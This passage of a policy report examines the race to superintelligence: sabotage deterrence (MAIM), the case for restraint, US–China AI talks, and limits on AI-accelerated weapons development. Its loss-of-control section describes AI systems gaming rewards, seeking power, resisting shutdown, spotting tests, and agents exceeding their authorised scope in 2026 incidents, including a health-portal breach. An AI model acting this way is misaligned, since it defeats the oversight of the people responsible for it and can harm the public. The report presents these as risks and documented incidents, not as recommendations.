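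The other numbers are just as uncertain. With a 15 per cent chance of war, an adviser who put the chance of dominance at 40 per cent instead of 30 would raise the benefit to 24 and make the attack look worthwhile. Adding a separate 10 per cent chance that the rival loses control, with the same loss of 100, would have the same effect. The calculation also assumes that a successful attack removes the danger. If the rival recovers in six months, the attacker has prevented only part of the loss. And if leaving the rival alone could also lead to war, only the extra risk of war from sabotage counts against it.

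A weaker attack can be worthwhile even when a bombing raid is not. If a covert cyberattack has a 20 per cent chance of working and a 1 per cent chance of causing war, its expected benefit is 6 and its expected loss is 1.5. States might therefore often attempt minor sabotage but never bomb a data centre. Minor sabotage might not slow a well-funded project enough to matter, however.

Delaney's estimate of whether MAIM will happen also relies on uncertain numbers. He uses the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives three premises:

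- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If both hold, the United States backs down to avoid a world war (about 60 per cent).

The product of these estimates is about 25 per cent. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten would give 15 per cent. Delaney supports the third premise by arguing that American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China might offer to slow its own AI work in return. But he also notes that American leaders might see concessions as weakness, or assume that China was bluffing because it has issued so many "final warnings" before.

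### Would the threat stop a determined rival?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller raised a basic objection in a 2025 commentary. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it might as well try. Suppose an attempt has a 40 per cent chance of surviving sabotage and success is worth 50 units to the state. Trying is then worth 20 units on average, while stopping is worth nothing. The threat works only if a failed attempt does the state more than about 33 units of harm on top of the lost project, perhaps through wrecked data centres or a wider conflict.

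Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state that refused to stop, because the state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose safer methods than recursion. They add that if the state fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its intentions. This last point is weaker than the others, because a state that only feared saboteurs would fortify its sites too.

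### Red lines that are hard to draw and hard to see

The RAND commentary also objects that there is no obvious moment to attack. A missile launch is a distinct event, but AI research can become more automated gradually. During 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents came to complete a much larger share of short research tasks, with no clear point at which recursion began. Delaney warns that a state could use "salami-slicing" tactics, expanding its computing power and training runs so gradually that no single step would justify an attack.

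In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people fear. A limit on the number of chips is easy to state, but a better method might allow recursive self-improvement with fewer chips. A ban on self-improvement comes closer to the danger, but it might also cover ordinary software that helps AI programs run faster. The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw difficulties in using them.

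Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise limit, and that a huge fleet of AI systems designing its own successors would clearly exceed any reasonable one. American generals have indicated that they could respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while AI systems would design their successors inside a company's computers. Rivals may also have left the grid alone for reasons other than fear of nuclear retaliation.

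David Abecassis, another critic, thinks recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could let states set earlier limits if waiting for recursion to begin would leave too little time to act.

Rivals also have to know how far each other's projects have progressed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this will be harder to observe than MAIM's proponents admit. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American research quite well, but thinks they may still fail to predict what it will lead to. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can develop into superintelligence, so the Chinese government might see the evidence and dismiss it.

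*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that MAIM would need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for governments to monitor and interfere with one another's projects. Projects are probably visible and open to sabotage today, because frontier training uses many thousands of chips, but this could change. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) favours deterrence over racing, partly because deterrence would slow both sides. But it warns that better AI surveillance may make covert sabotage less and less feasible, which would leave states few options between spying and open attack.

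The RAND authors fear that states watching each other so closely would make mistakes, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence is dangerous when states can't see each other's projects clearly, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to the claim that MAIM creates the uncertainty. But a government that has promised to attack when a rival reaches a certain point has more reason to act on a false alarm than one that has promised to wait.

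### Dispersed computers and copied models

A rival may have too many AI sites to sabotage. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that American companies might continue their work in fortified underground data centres, or spread a training run over many places.

Hendrycks and Khoja think attackers have an easier task. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Companies could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow their research. The two sides therefore disagree less about today's data centres than about how much of the industry an attacker would have to disable and how quickly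 developers could disperse the rest.

Bombing a data centre also does not destroy a model if its owner has kept a copy elsewhere. Delaney notes that if China could keep stealing American models during a recursion, the United States might never gain a large lead and China would have no need for sabotage. He adds that China might still fall behind because it has fewer chips to run the stolen models on. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) shares the sceptics' doubt that a short lead could become decisive, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursion to widen such a lead. Theft would keep the lead from widening only if the follower could keep copying models as fast as the leader improved them.

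### The danger of escalation

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Mueller explains why sabotage could be hard to deter. A state that is losing the race might sacrifice some of its own AI industry to damage its rival's much stronger one, because the rival would lose more. The leading state would therefore have to threaten something worse than equal damage, and the saboteur might not believe the threat. Mueller is confident that some attacks would be too small or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, but neither side could be sure in advance where that limit was.

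An existing conflict would make attacks on AI projects more likely. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would raise the chance that a crisis there became a war. Delaney notes that strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. Both sides could then damage AI projects without having decided that superintelligence was close.

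The RAND researchers call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage would be self-defence, although the lawfulness of preventive force is disputed. They also argue that states will turn to sabotage anyway, so it is safer to agree on rules. If they are right, clear warnings could prevent a panicked attack, but if states would otherwise have left each other's projects alone, the warnings could persuade them to prepare attacks they had not considered. Mazarr sees little sign that Washington or Beijing currently expects a sudden strategic defeat. That is evidence against an immediate rush to sabotage, though governments might change their minds if AI advanced quickly.

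### Proposals from 2026 to protect AI projects instead

Mazarr proposes an alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would watch the other's progress closely, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to disrupt. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would offer a chance of world domination. Like Frelinger and Mueller's proposal to protect the American AI industry, his plan is meant to make a sudden attack pointless.

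*AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. Officials would keep the detailed plans secret and publish a shorter, less specific warning. This policy would discourage the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

The proposals also give companies conflicting advice about security. Delaney says that supporters of MAIM should not want companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to observe projects and disrupt them with cyberattacks instead of missiles. Mazarr wants developers to hide, disperse and fortify their systems. Mueller points out that a state cannot get the full benefit of both protection and deliberate vulnerability. He adds that keeping the American AI industry vulnerable would be difficult because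 it is large, has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned.

Mazarr's plan depends heavily on his forecast that progress will be gradual. He concedes that if a single decisive threshold came into view, one or both countries might face the possibility of strategic defeat. Promises not to attack would then be hardest to keep, and a state that had spent years protecting its AI projects would be better able to cross the threshold without interference.

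## The case for restraint: arms races, accidental war and loss of control

Threats of sabotage and promises not to attack are ways to manage a race to superintelligence, but advocates of restraint want states to avoid the race itself. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state that races could lose to its rival, provoke a war or build a system that nobody can control. Past arms races carried the first two dangers, but the third is new.

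At most one state can win a race to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues see no guarantee that it would be the United States. They doubt that China is racing now, but think constant American talk of a race could push it to start. A government that fears what the winner would do to the loser has good reason not to make its rival try harder.

### How a race could lead to war by accident

Governments can count aircraft and missiles, but they have only imprecise tests for AI capability. Two governments could therefore enter a crisis each believing it was the stronger. Rendall and colleagues note that secret hacking could make this worse. If one side has broken into the other's command network, the victim still thinks its forces will work, the intruder thinks they won't, and both expect to win.

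A race would also speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide. Several governments have promised that people will control the launch of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues are not sure that every nuclear power would keep to this. They cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which would have helped the country retaliate after an attack had killed its leaders. A weaker state that was falling further behind might want a similar system. Rendall and colleagues accept that a machine might decide more rationally than a person. But it might also miss things that people grasp intuitively, repeat the biases in its training data or be deceived by an enemy.

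*Against racing to AGI*, the earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that hotlines between leaders are less useful when there is no time to call. A country that believed, even mistakenly, that AI had found its missiles could be quicker to fire them.

These arguments are about incentives, and there has been no war between AI-equipped nuclear powers to test them against. Armed forces would automate even without a race to superintelligence, so deciding not to race would remove only part of the danger.

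### Loss of control in a military system

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train systems partly by rewarding good results, and a capable system may find a way to earn the reward without doing what anyone wanted. For example, an air-defence system rewarded for every hour without enemy aircraft in its zone might learn that destroying airfields across the border works better than waiting. Good behaviour in training doesn't rule this out, because many goals can produce the same behaviour, and frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them.

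A system could do great harm without being hostile. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, so Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence with the wrong goal would probably seek both and resist being shut down. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that same year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

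Arming a superintelligence would make a failure more dangerous because the system could do serious physical damage at once, without first having to persuade people or break into other machines. If it could also act without approval, its operators might learn of a mistake only after it had acted. During a war, they might then hesitate to switch it off because that would leave the country undefended.

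Secrecy would make faults harder to find. *Demonstrating Restraint* explains that the US defence secretary can restrict reports on some highly classified weapons programmes to a few senior members of the relevant congressional committees and their staff. Outside researchers could not examine a system in such a programme.

Rivalry could also affect what developers train a system to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the designers of a military AI would have reason to encourage power-seeking, because the system has to prevail over a powerful enemy. They concede that states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, which makes the extra danger hard to estimate.

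AI agents exceeded their authorised scope several times in 2026, according to incident reports from OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute that Rendall and colleagues cite. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia's government said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals. These cases show that developers sometimes fail to keep agents within limits even when they have strong reasons to. They involved civilian systems, so they don't show how often a military system with tighter controls would do the same, or that a more capable system would try to seize power. But they are a reason to doubt that written orders alone will keep an AI within its limits.

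### Why racing makes safety harder

Supporters of racing can answer that faster progress also helps safety research, because researchers need powerful models to study and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development went twice as fast, researchers would have only half as long to use each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaced it. Developers in a race would also have reason to put most of their people and computers into making models more capable.

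Much safety research consists of tests to detect when a system is becoming dangerous. These tests are useful only if the developer can stop, and a developer in a race may feel unable to. Other precautions depend on legislation, public debate or diplomacy, which AI can't speed up much. Even if alignment were solved, a perfectly obedient superintelligence could serve a dictator, and fear of it could start a preventive war.

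The number of competitors also matters, because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there would be about a 41 per cent chance that at least one would go ahead.

Aschenbrenner proposes using part of an American lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that even if China did not attack first, the United States might not use its lead this way, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. Aschenbrenner also fears lasting totalitarian rule, but an American monopoly could itself help a dictator come to power in the United States.

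### Would restraint hand the advantage to a rival?

The most serious objection to restraint is that a cautious state could end up at the mercy of a reckless one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine it with a simple game in which two states each choose whether to race. They first give each outcome the value a supporter of racing would give it, then revise two of the values. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

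| The state | Its rival | Value to the state, according to supporters of racing | Revised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Refrains | 4 | 3 |
| Refrains | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |

The original payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they refrained. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a two-sided race because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage.

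Under the revised numbers, racing and refraining are equally good if the rival refrains, but racing is still better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore also depends on the state's choice affecting what its rival does. As an illustration, suppose the values are exact amounts and the rival is 90 per cent likely to race if the state races. Racing is then worth 1.2 on average. Refraining is worth more only if it lowers the rival's chance of racing below 60 per cent.

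Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe restraint could have a large effect, because the rival would have less to fear. They add that a state could hold back and still use deterrence, or an agreement with penalties for breaking it, to keep its rival from racing. They take no position on what a state should do if it were certain its rival would race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

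Rendall and colleagues argue that China can still be influenced. They point out that researchers move between countries and that companies publish many of their best models, which would be odd in an all-out race. They add that governments have not imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that the United States has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. This is reasonable evidence about what governments are doing openly, but it would not reveal a secret project, and China could speed up later without announcing it.

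The objection also looks weaker if a second competitor makes a shared disaster more likely. Tan's model, in which fear of disaster does not stop a race, assumes that one state's caution has no effect on the risk. In the earlier example, winning was worth 50 and each state lost 1,000 in a disaster. A state with an even chance of winning would gain 25 on average by joining the race. If joining raised the chance of disaster by more than 2.5 percentage points, the state would lose more than it gained on average, even if its rival was certain to race. Nobody has measured that increase.

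Rendall and colleagues want states to share what they learn about alignment, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. This kind of restraint would require states to give up little. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison isn't perfect, because better control could also make an AI more useful as a weapon.

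### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

A state could also keep its lead but convince others that it would not use that lead to destroy them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest consider how the United States might do this. Their plan does not require the country to slow its AI research, so the objection about falling behind mostly doesn't apply.

Making the promise believable is difficult. A president might sincerely promise to respect China's survival, but a later president might break that promise, and the temptation to do so would grow with American power. Patell and Guest show in a mathematical model that a promise restrains an aggressive government only if the government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. If domination is worth 100 and the loss of reputation from breaking the promise is 20, an aggressive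 government will make the promise, wait until it has the advantage and then attack. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and other countries could do little to a state that dominated them.

Spending money as a gesture of goodwill doesn't solve the problem, because an aggressive government would gladly pay too. It has even more to gain than a peaceful one from preventing an early attack.

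Patell and Guest look for penalties that would be harder to escape. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But a country with superintelligence might seize the chips first, or be so rich that it did not need them. The United States could also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could trick the sensors and that the United States had no ordinary weapons capable of the same attack. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

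They also suggest steps that need no new technology. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the wording would need care. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a short attack by AI. New rules could also alarm rivals, who might infer that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

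These steps would not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it, but a less certain rival might need only a little reassurance. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 40 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then gain it, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would use that advantage against them. They would put the overall danger at 10 per cent. If American restraint halved their last estimate, the danger would fall to 5 per cent. That would prevent a war if China would attack only when it put the danger above, say, 8 per cent.

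Some people would still call this an undue concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be protecting itself from a preventive war. The United States sometimes made a similar choice in the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces to preserve stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

### The US–China AI dialogue

Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss the risks of AI, but not to limit their competition. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue that the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the same plan for talks on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but the American text uses "Super Intelligence" where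 the Chinese uses "AI". The American term doesn't mean that the talks are about superintelligence in the researchers' sense. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept writing "artificial intelligence", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the presidents to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert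 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the current relationship allows.

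Such a channel could reduce the danger of accidental war without slowing the race. If an American AI agent disabled part of China's power grid by mistake, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But American officials would have to discover the mistake in time and be willing to admit it. Chinese officials would then have to believe them, even though a deliberate attacker might send the same message.

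## How far AI could speed up weapons design

If AI could turn an idea into a finished weapon within months, rivals would have little time to negotiate or sabotage the project, though they might have years if it could only shorten the design work. The tenfold speed-ups that Aschenbrenner and Pruet and colleagues imagine mostly concern research, and a weapon needs much more than research. Pruet and colleagues also quote the Microsoft chief executive's goal of compressing the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, which is mostly about research too.

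### From an idea to a working weapon

Weapons development begins with a concept stage, in which officers and analysts identify a threat, decide what a new weapon has to do and compare ways of doing it. AI can shorten this stage a great deal, because most of it is reading and calculation. It could also combine ideas from fields whose researchers rarely meet. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, cites research by Sourati and Evans on why some discoveries come late. They found that important discoveries about materials slowed by more than half on average when several personal connections separated the scientists who held the necessary ideas.

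pimpale expects an early superintelligence to first reach technologies that people already foresee and would otherwise develop within 20 to 50 years. If so, the concept stage would be nearly over before the AI began, and how soon the weapon appeared would depend on the later stages.

Engineers next settle the weapon's shape, materials and electronics and simulate how it will behave. AI can try far more variants than people can, provided the simulation is accurate. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a review of 104 costly American programmes by Congress's auditors, describes a naval surveillance ship whose design could benefit from this. Small changes in weight alter how its twin hull sits in the water. In January 2026 only about 20 per cent of its functional design was complete, and the Navy had already delayed the first ship's expected delivery by four years.

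People then build a prototype and test it. AI can choose the most informative tests and interpret the results, but an engine still has to run long enough to show wear, and a ship has to go to sea in bad weather. The auditors generally count a technology as mature only once a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a fast-track route started with technology below that standard, and many struggled to finish it in time.

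Production needs factories, materials and skilled workers. Fielding means that military units receive the weapon and learn to operate and maintain it. The Pentagon calls the point at which they can do this initial operational capability. pimpale notes that a new weapon may fit badly with existing forces, or fail when soldiers first try it outside the laboratory. The 43 major programmes in GAO's review that have reached initial capability took 11 years on average to get there. The average for the whole portfolio is now just over 12 years, and GAO expects it to rise.

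### The limit on the speed-up

Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it applies to weapons programmes too:

time with AI = time for the other stages + (time for design ÷ speed-up)

Suppose a 12-year programme spends half its time on design, and AI does that half 100 times faster. Design then takes about three weeks instead of six years, but the other stages still take six years, so the programme takes about 6.1 years. If design makes up 80 per cent of the programme, the total falls to about 2.5 years. The table gives the programme's length in years for other design shares and speed-ups.

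| Share of the 12 years spent on design | Design 10 times faster | Design 100 times faster | Design takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Once AI has made design ten times faster, greater intelligence saves little more time unless it also shortens other stages. In the 50 per cent case, making design 100 times faster instead of 10 times saves only about six more months. To make the whole programme ten times faster, AI would have to speed up stages that now take at least 90 per cent of the time.

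The formula treats the stages as separate, but in practice they affect one another. The US Navy started building its Constellation-class frigate before the design was stable. In November 2025, after years of design changes, it cut the order from 20 ships to two. A better design would have saved time in the shipyard as well, so the formula can understate how much time AI would save. It can also overstate the savings, because when a prototype fails, AI might correct the design overnight, but engineers would still have to build and test another prototype.

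Some delays have little to do with engineering. The Navy moved its first purchase of a new attack submarine from 2035 to 2040 because of budget limits. A control system for GPS satellites, largely made up of software, took more than 13 years and $7 billion before an Air Force official recommended cancelling it. GAO had earlier found that the developers were not acting on users' feedback. AI could have written the code faster, but the developers would still have had to find out what the operators needed.

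### A submarine and a drone

The US Navy's Columbia-class submarine shows how long the later stages can take. Generous and colleagues write that construction of the first boat formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, but 2031 is the year of its first scheduled patrol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2023). GAO gives an official delivery estimate of March 2029, at least 18 months later than the contract requires, and initial operational capability in October 2030. The shipbuilder hopes to deliver the boat more than a year earlier, and a Navy official quoted by Breaking Defense has said it is on track for 2028.

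Better design software would do little for this boat now. Only two American shipyards can build nuclear-powered ships, and about 70 per cent of critical submarine suppliers are the only source of what they make, according to the 2025 edition of the same Congressional Research Service briefing. Adding workers doesn't always help either, because there is less room to work as equipment fills the hull. The Navy plans to order the last ten of its 12 boats one a year until 2035. A state that invented a superweapon of similar complexity would face a similar wait between building the first working one and having enough to be useful.

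The Navy has moved faster in the past. It set up the Polaris missile programme in late 1955 and had a submarine armed with the missiles on patrol by November 1960. To save time, the builders inserted a missile section into an attack submarine already under construction. Polaris had the highest national priority, and its submarine was much smaller and simpler than a Columbia. Part of today's 12-year average therefore comes from choices that a government that felt threatened could change without AI.

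Wartime drone development in Ukraine has been faster still. Since 2022, Ukrainian and Russian manufacturers have changed the radios, software and airframes of small drones within weeks or months, as each side learned to jam the other's drones. In 2024 Russia began using drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which jamming can't affect, and Ukraine was fielding its own within about a year. Ukraine's government says its manufacturers made more than two million drones in 2024.

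This is possible because the drones use cheap commercial parts, the designers hear from soldiers almost immediately, and a failed model costs little. GAO finds a similar pattern in leading commercial companies, which develop products in short cycles and invest more in a product as it proves successful. AI could shorten these cycles. If a new drone takes twelve weeks and eight of them are spent on design, cutting the design time to almost nothing would let a manufacturer produce about three generations in the time its rival needed for one.

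The first military effects of faster design might come from cheap weapons that can go from drawing to battlefield in a month. Pruet and colleagues point out that the war in Ukraine has cast doubt on how well large weapons survive against uncrewed ones. A state may therefore not need to match its rival's most complex weapons, although a small drone can't replace a ballistic missile submarine and nobody can build nuclear-powered ships by trial and error.

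### AI in the defence laboratories

The American weapons laboratories have begun to use general-purpose AI models. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that scientists from all three US nuclear weapons laboratories share. Generous and colleagues, writing that November, give no figure for how much time AI has saved in weapons work. They say the national security agencies can still make little use of the most powerful models for many of their most important needs, because they lack computers and a quick way to buy the technology.

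The gains they do report come from civilian science. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, runs up to 45,000 times faster than a conventional simulation. Hardware alone would not have delivered that speedup until 2045 if computers had continued to double in speed every 18 months. Another AI system identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken researchers 160 years at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. These gains are relevant to weapons because weapons designers use similarly complex physics simulations and need better materials for missiles, armour and stealth.

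Both numbers overstate how much sooner a finished product would arrive. FourCastNet learned from decades of weather records, and no such records exist for a new type of weapon. The materials were mostly computer predictions, so a chemist would still have to make each one and test whether it was useful. Both systems sped up only one step, and by Amdahl's law the time the other steps take limits the total speedup.

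Generous and colleagues also make an argument about cost. They imagine six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who produce one promising codebreaking idea a year, at a cost of more than a million dollars. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each idea costs 30 cents, so the AI would be worth using even if each of its ideas were three million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea.

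AI can speed up weapons design only where its answers are easy to check. A computer can tell at once whether a proposed method has broken a code. Generous and colleagues group new ways of identifying undersea vehicles with codebreaking, but a sensor that works well in simulation would still need trials at sea. If each trial cost a million dollars, most of a thousand proposed sensors would wait a long time to be tested.

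They know of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but warn that another country would keep such a breakthrough secret. To find out what is possible, they want the laboratories to build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", in which large numbers of AI agents would search for new weapons and new threats. They guess, without offering evidence, that rivals are already generating and evaluating tens of thousands of breakthroughs a week this way, or soon will be. Their own institution would benefit from the investment. Pruet is also the first author of the OpenAI paper, so the two papers don't independently support the same conclusion.

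Engineers outside these laboratories have been slow to adopt even older digital methods. Few programmes told GAO that they had a digital twin (a virtual copy of a weapon, updated with data from the real one) or that they tested a complete digital prototype. The Columbia programme has a 3D model of some of its systems but no plans for a digital twin. The managers of the next attack submarine plan to use digital twins so that they can rely less on physical prototypes, but the Navy won't buy the first boat until 2040.

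AI could also slow some research down. Pruet and colleagues quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who suggest that if AI makes good predictions from a wrong theory, scientists may keep the theory for longer. Weapons designers could have this problem if a model fitted past tests well and then failed on a design unlike any that had been tested.

### Knowing how a weapon works and being able to make it

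Written instructions leave out much of what a skilled worker knows, such as how a material should look halfway through a process or which small error will ruin it. This tacit knowledge usually comes from practice. In the 2000s American laboratories needed years to relearn how to make a material for an old nuclear warhead, even though the United States had invented it. Earlier staff had kept few records, and almost everyone who had made the material had left.

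In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help beginners with this kind of practical work. In a randomised trial, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, attempted five tasks representing the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them the procedures or told them which materials to use. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off.

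The main result was that AI made no significant difference. Four of the AI group completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the internet group (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, however, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers later combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62 times, and the lower end would mean that AI was a hindrance.

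Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. On a task that needed more specialised analysis, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they could watch somebody do the work.

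Hong and colleagues note that leading models were already outperforming experts on some written biology tests, so high scores did not lead to much practical success. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are considerably stronger. Better models might recommend the right materials, but it is less certain how much they could help a beginner with unsteady hands. A model that watched through a camera and corrected each mistake might help more than one that answered typed questions.

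The trial is more relevant to terrorists than to governments, because a state weapons programme employs experienced technicians who can carry out a good plan and notice when a bad one is going wrong. Even skilled staff may not be enough. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its biological attacks failed and its chemical attacks killed far fewer people than it intended. Nuclear weapons also require enriched uranium or plutonium, as pimpale notes. An AI could explain how a weapon works without making the facilities that produce these materials cheaper or easier to hide.

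### Automated laboratories and robot factories

People who expect a much greater speed-up think AI will take over testing and production as well as design. Simulation could replace some tests. The United States has maintained its nuclear warheads since 1992 without a nuclear test explosion, relying on computer models, laboratory experiments and inspections. Its scientists could check the models against data from more than a thousand earlier tests, and they were mostly maintaining designs that had already worked. Engineers simulating an entirely new weapon would have much less data to check the results against, so they would have more reason to doubt them, especially for the most original parts of the design.

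Automated laboratories could perform the tests that remain. AI chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result determines the next one. Pruet and colleagues describe optimists who expect large gains from joining these steps. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and disputed that any of the compounds was new. The robots worked quickly, but the software had trouble identifying what they had made. Better AI could correct that weakness, but some tests would still take a fixed time, for example because a material has to age.

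Aschenbrenner is the main advocate of the next step, in which robots build the weapons and more robots. This would remove the largest part of the delay that design software cannot reduce. Suppose that design, testing and production each take four years of a 12-year programme. If AI makes design 100 times faster, about eight years remain. Simulation and automated laboratories might then cut testing to one year, leaving about five. If robot factories also cut production to one year, the whole programme takes about two. None of these changes alone would bring it below eight years.

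Robot production could also increase the number of weapons. If 10,000 factory robots doubled in number every year, there would be 320,000 after five years. If they doubled every six months, there would be about 10 million. The doubling time depends on the slowest input, which could be electricity, computer chips, refined metals or a part that only one company makes. Robots would also have to work reliably in places designed for people, or someone would have to rebuild the factories first.

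Robots might relieve only some of the delays in American submarine building. The yards are completing about one Virginia-class attack submarine a year, half the Navy's goal, and GAO attributes the delays to late materials and a shortage of experienced workers. Robots that could weld and fit pipes would ease the worker shortage, but they would do little about late materials unless the suppliers had them too. Many parts have only one supplier, so a single unautomated factory could delay an entire submarine.

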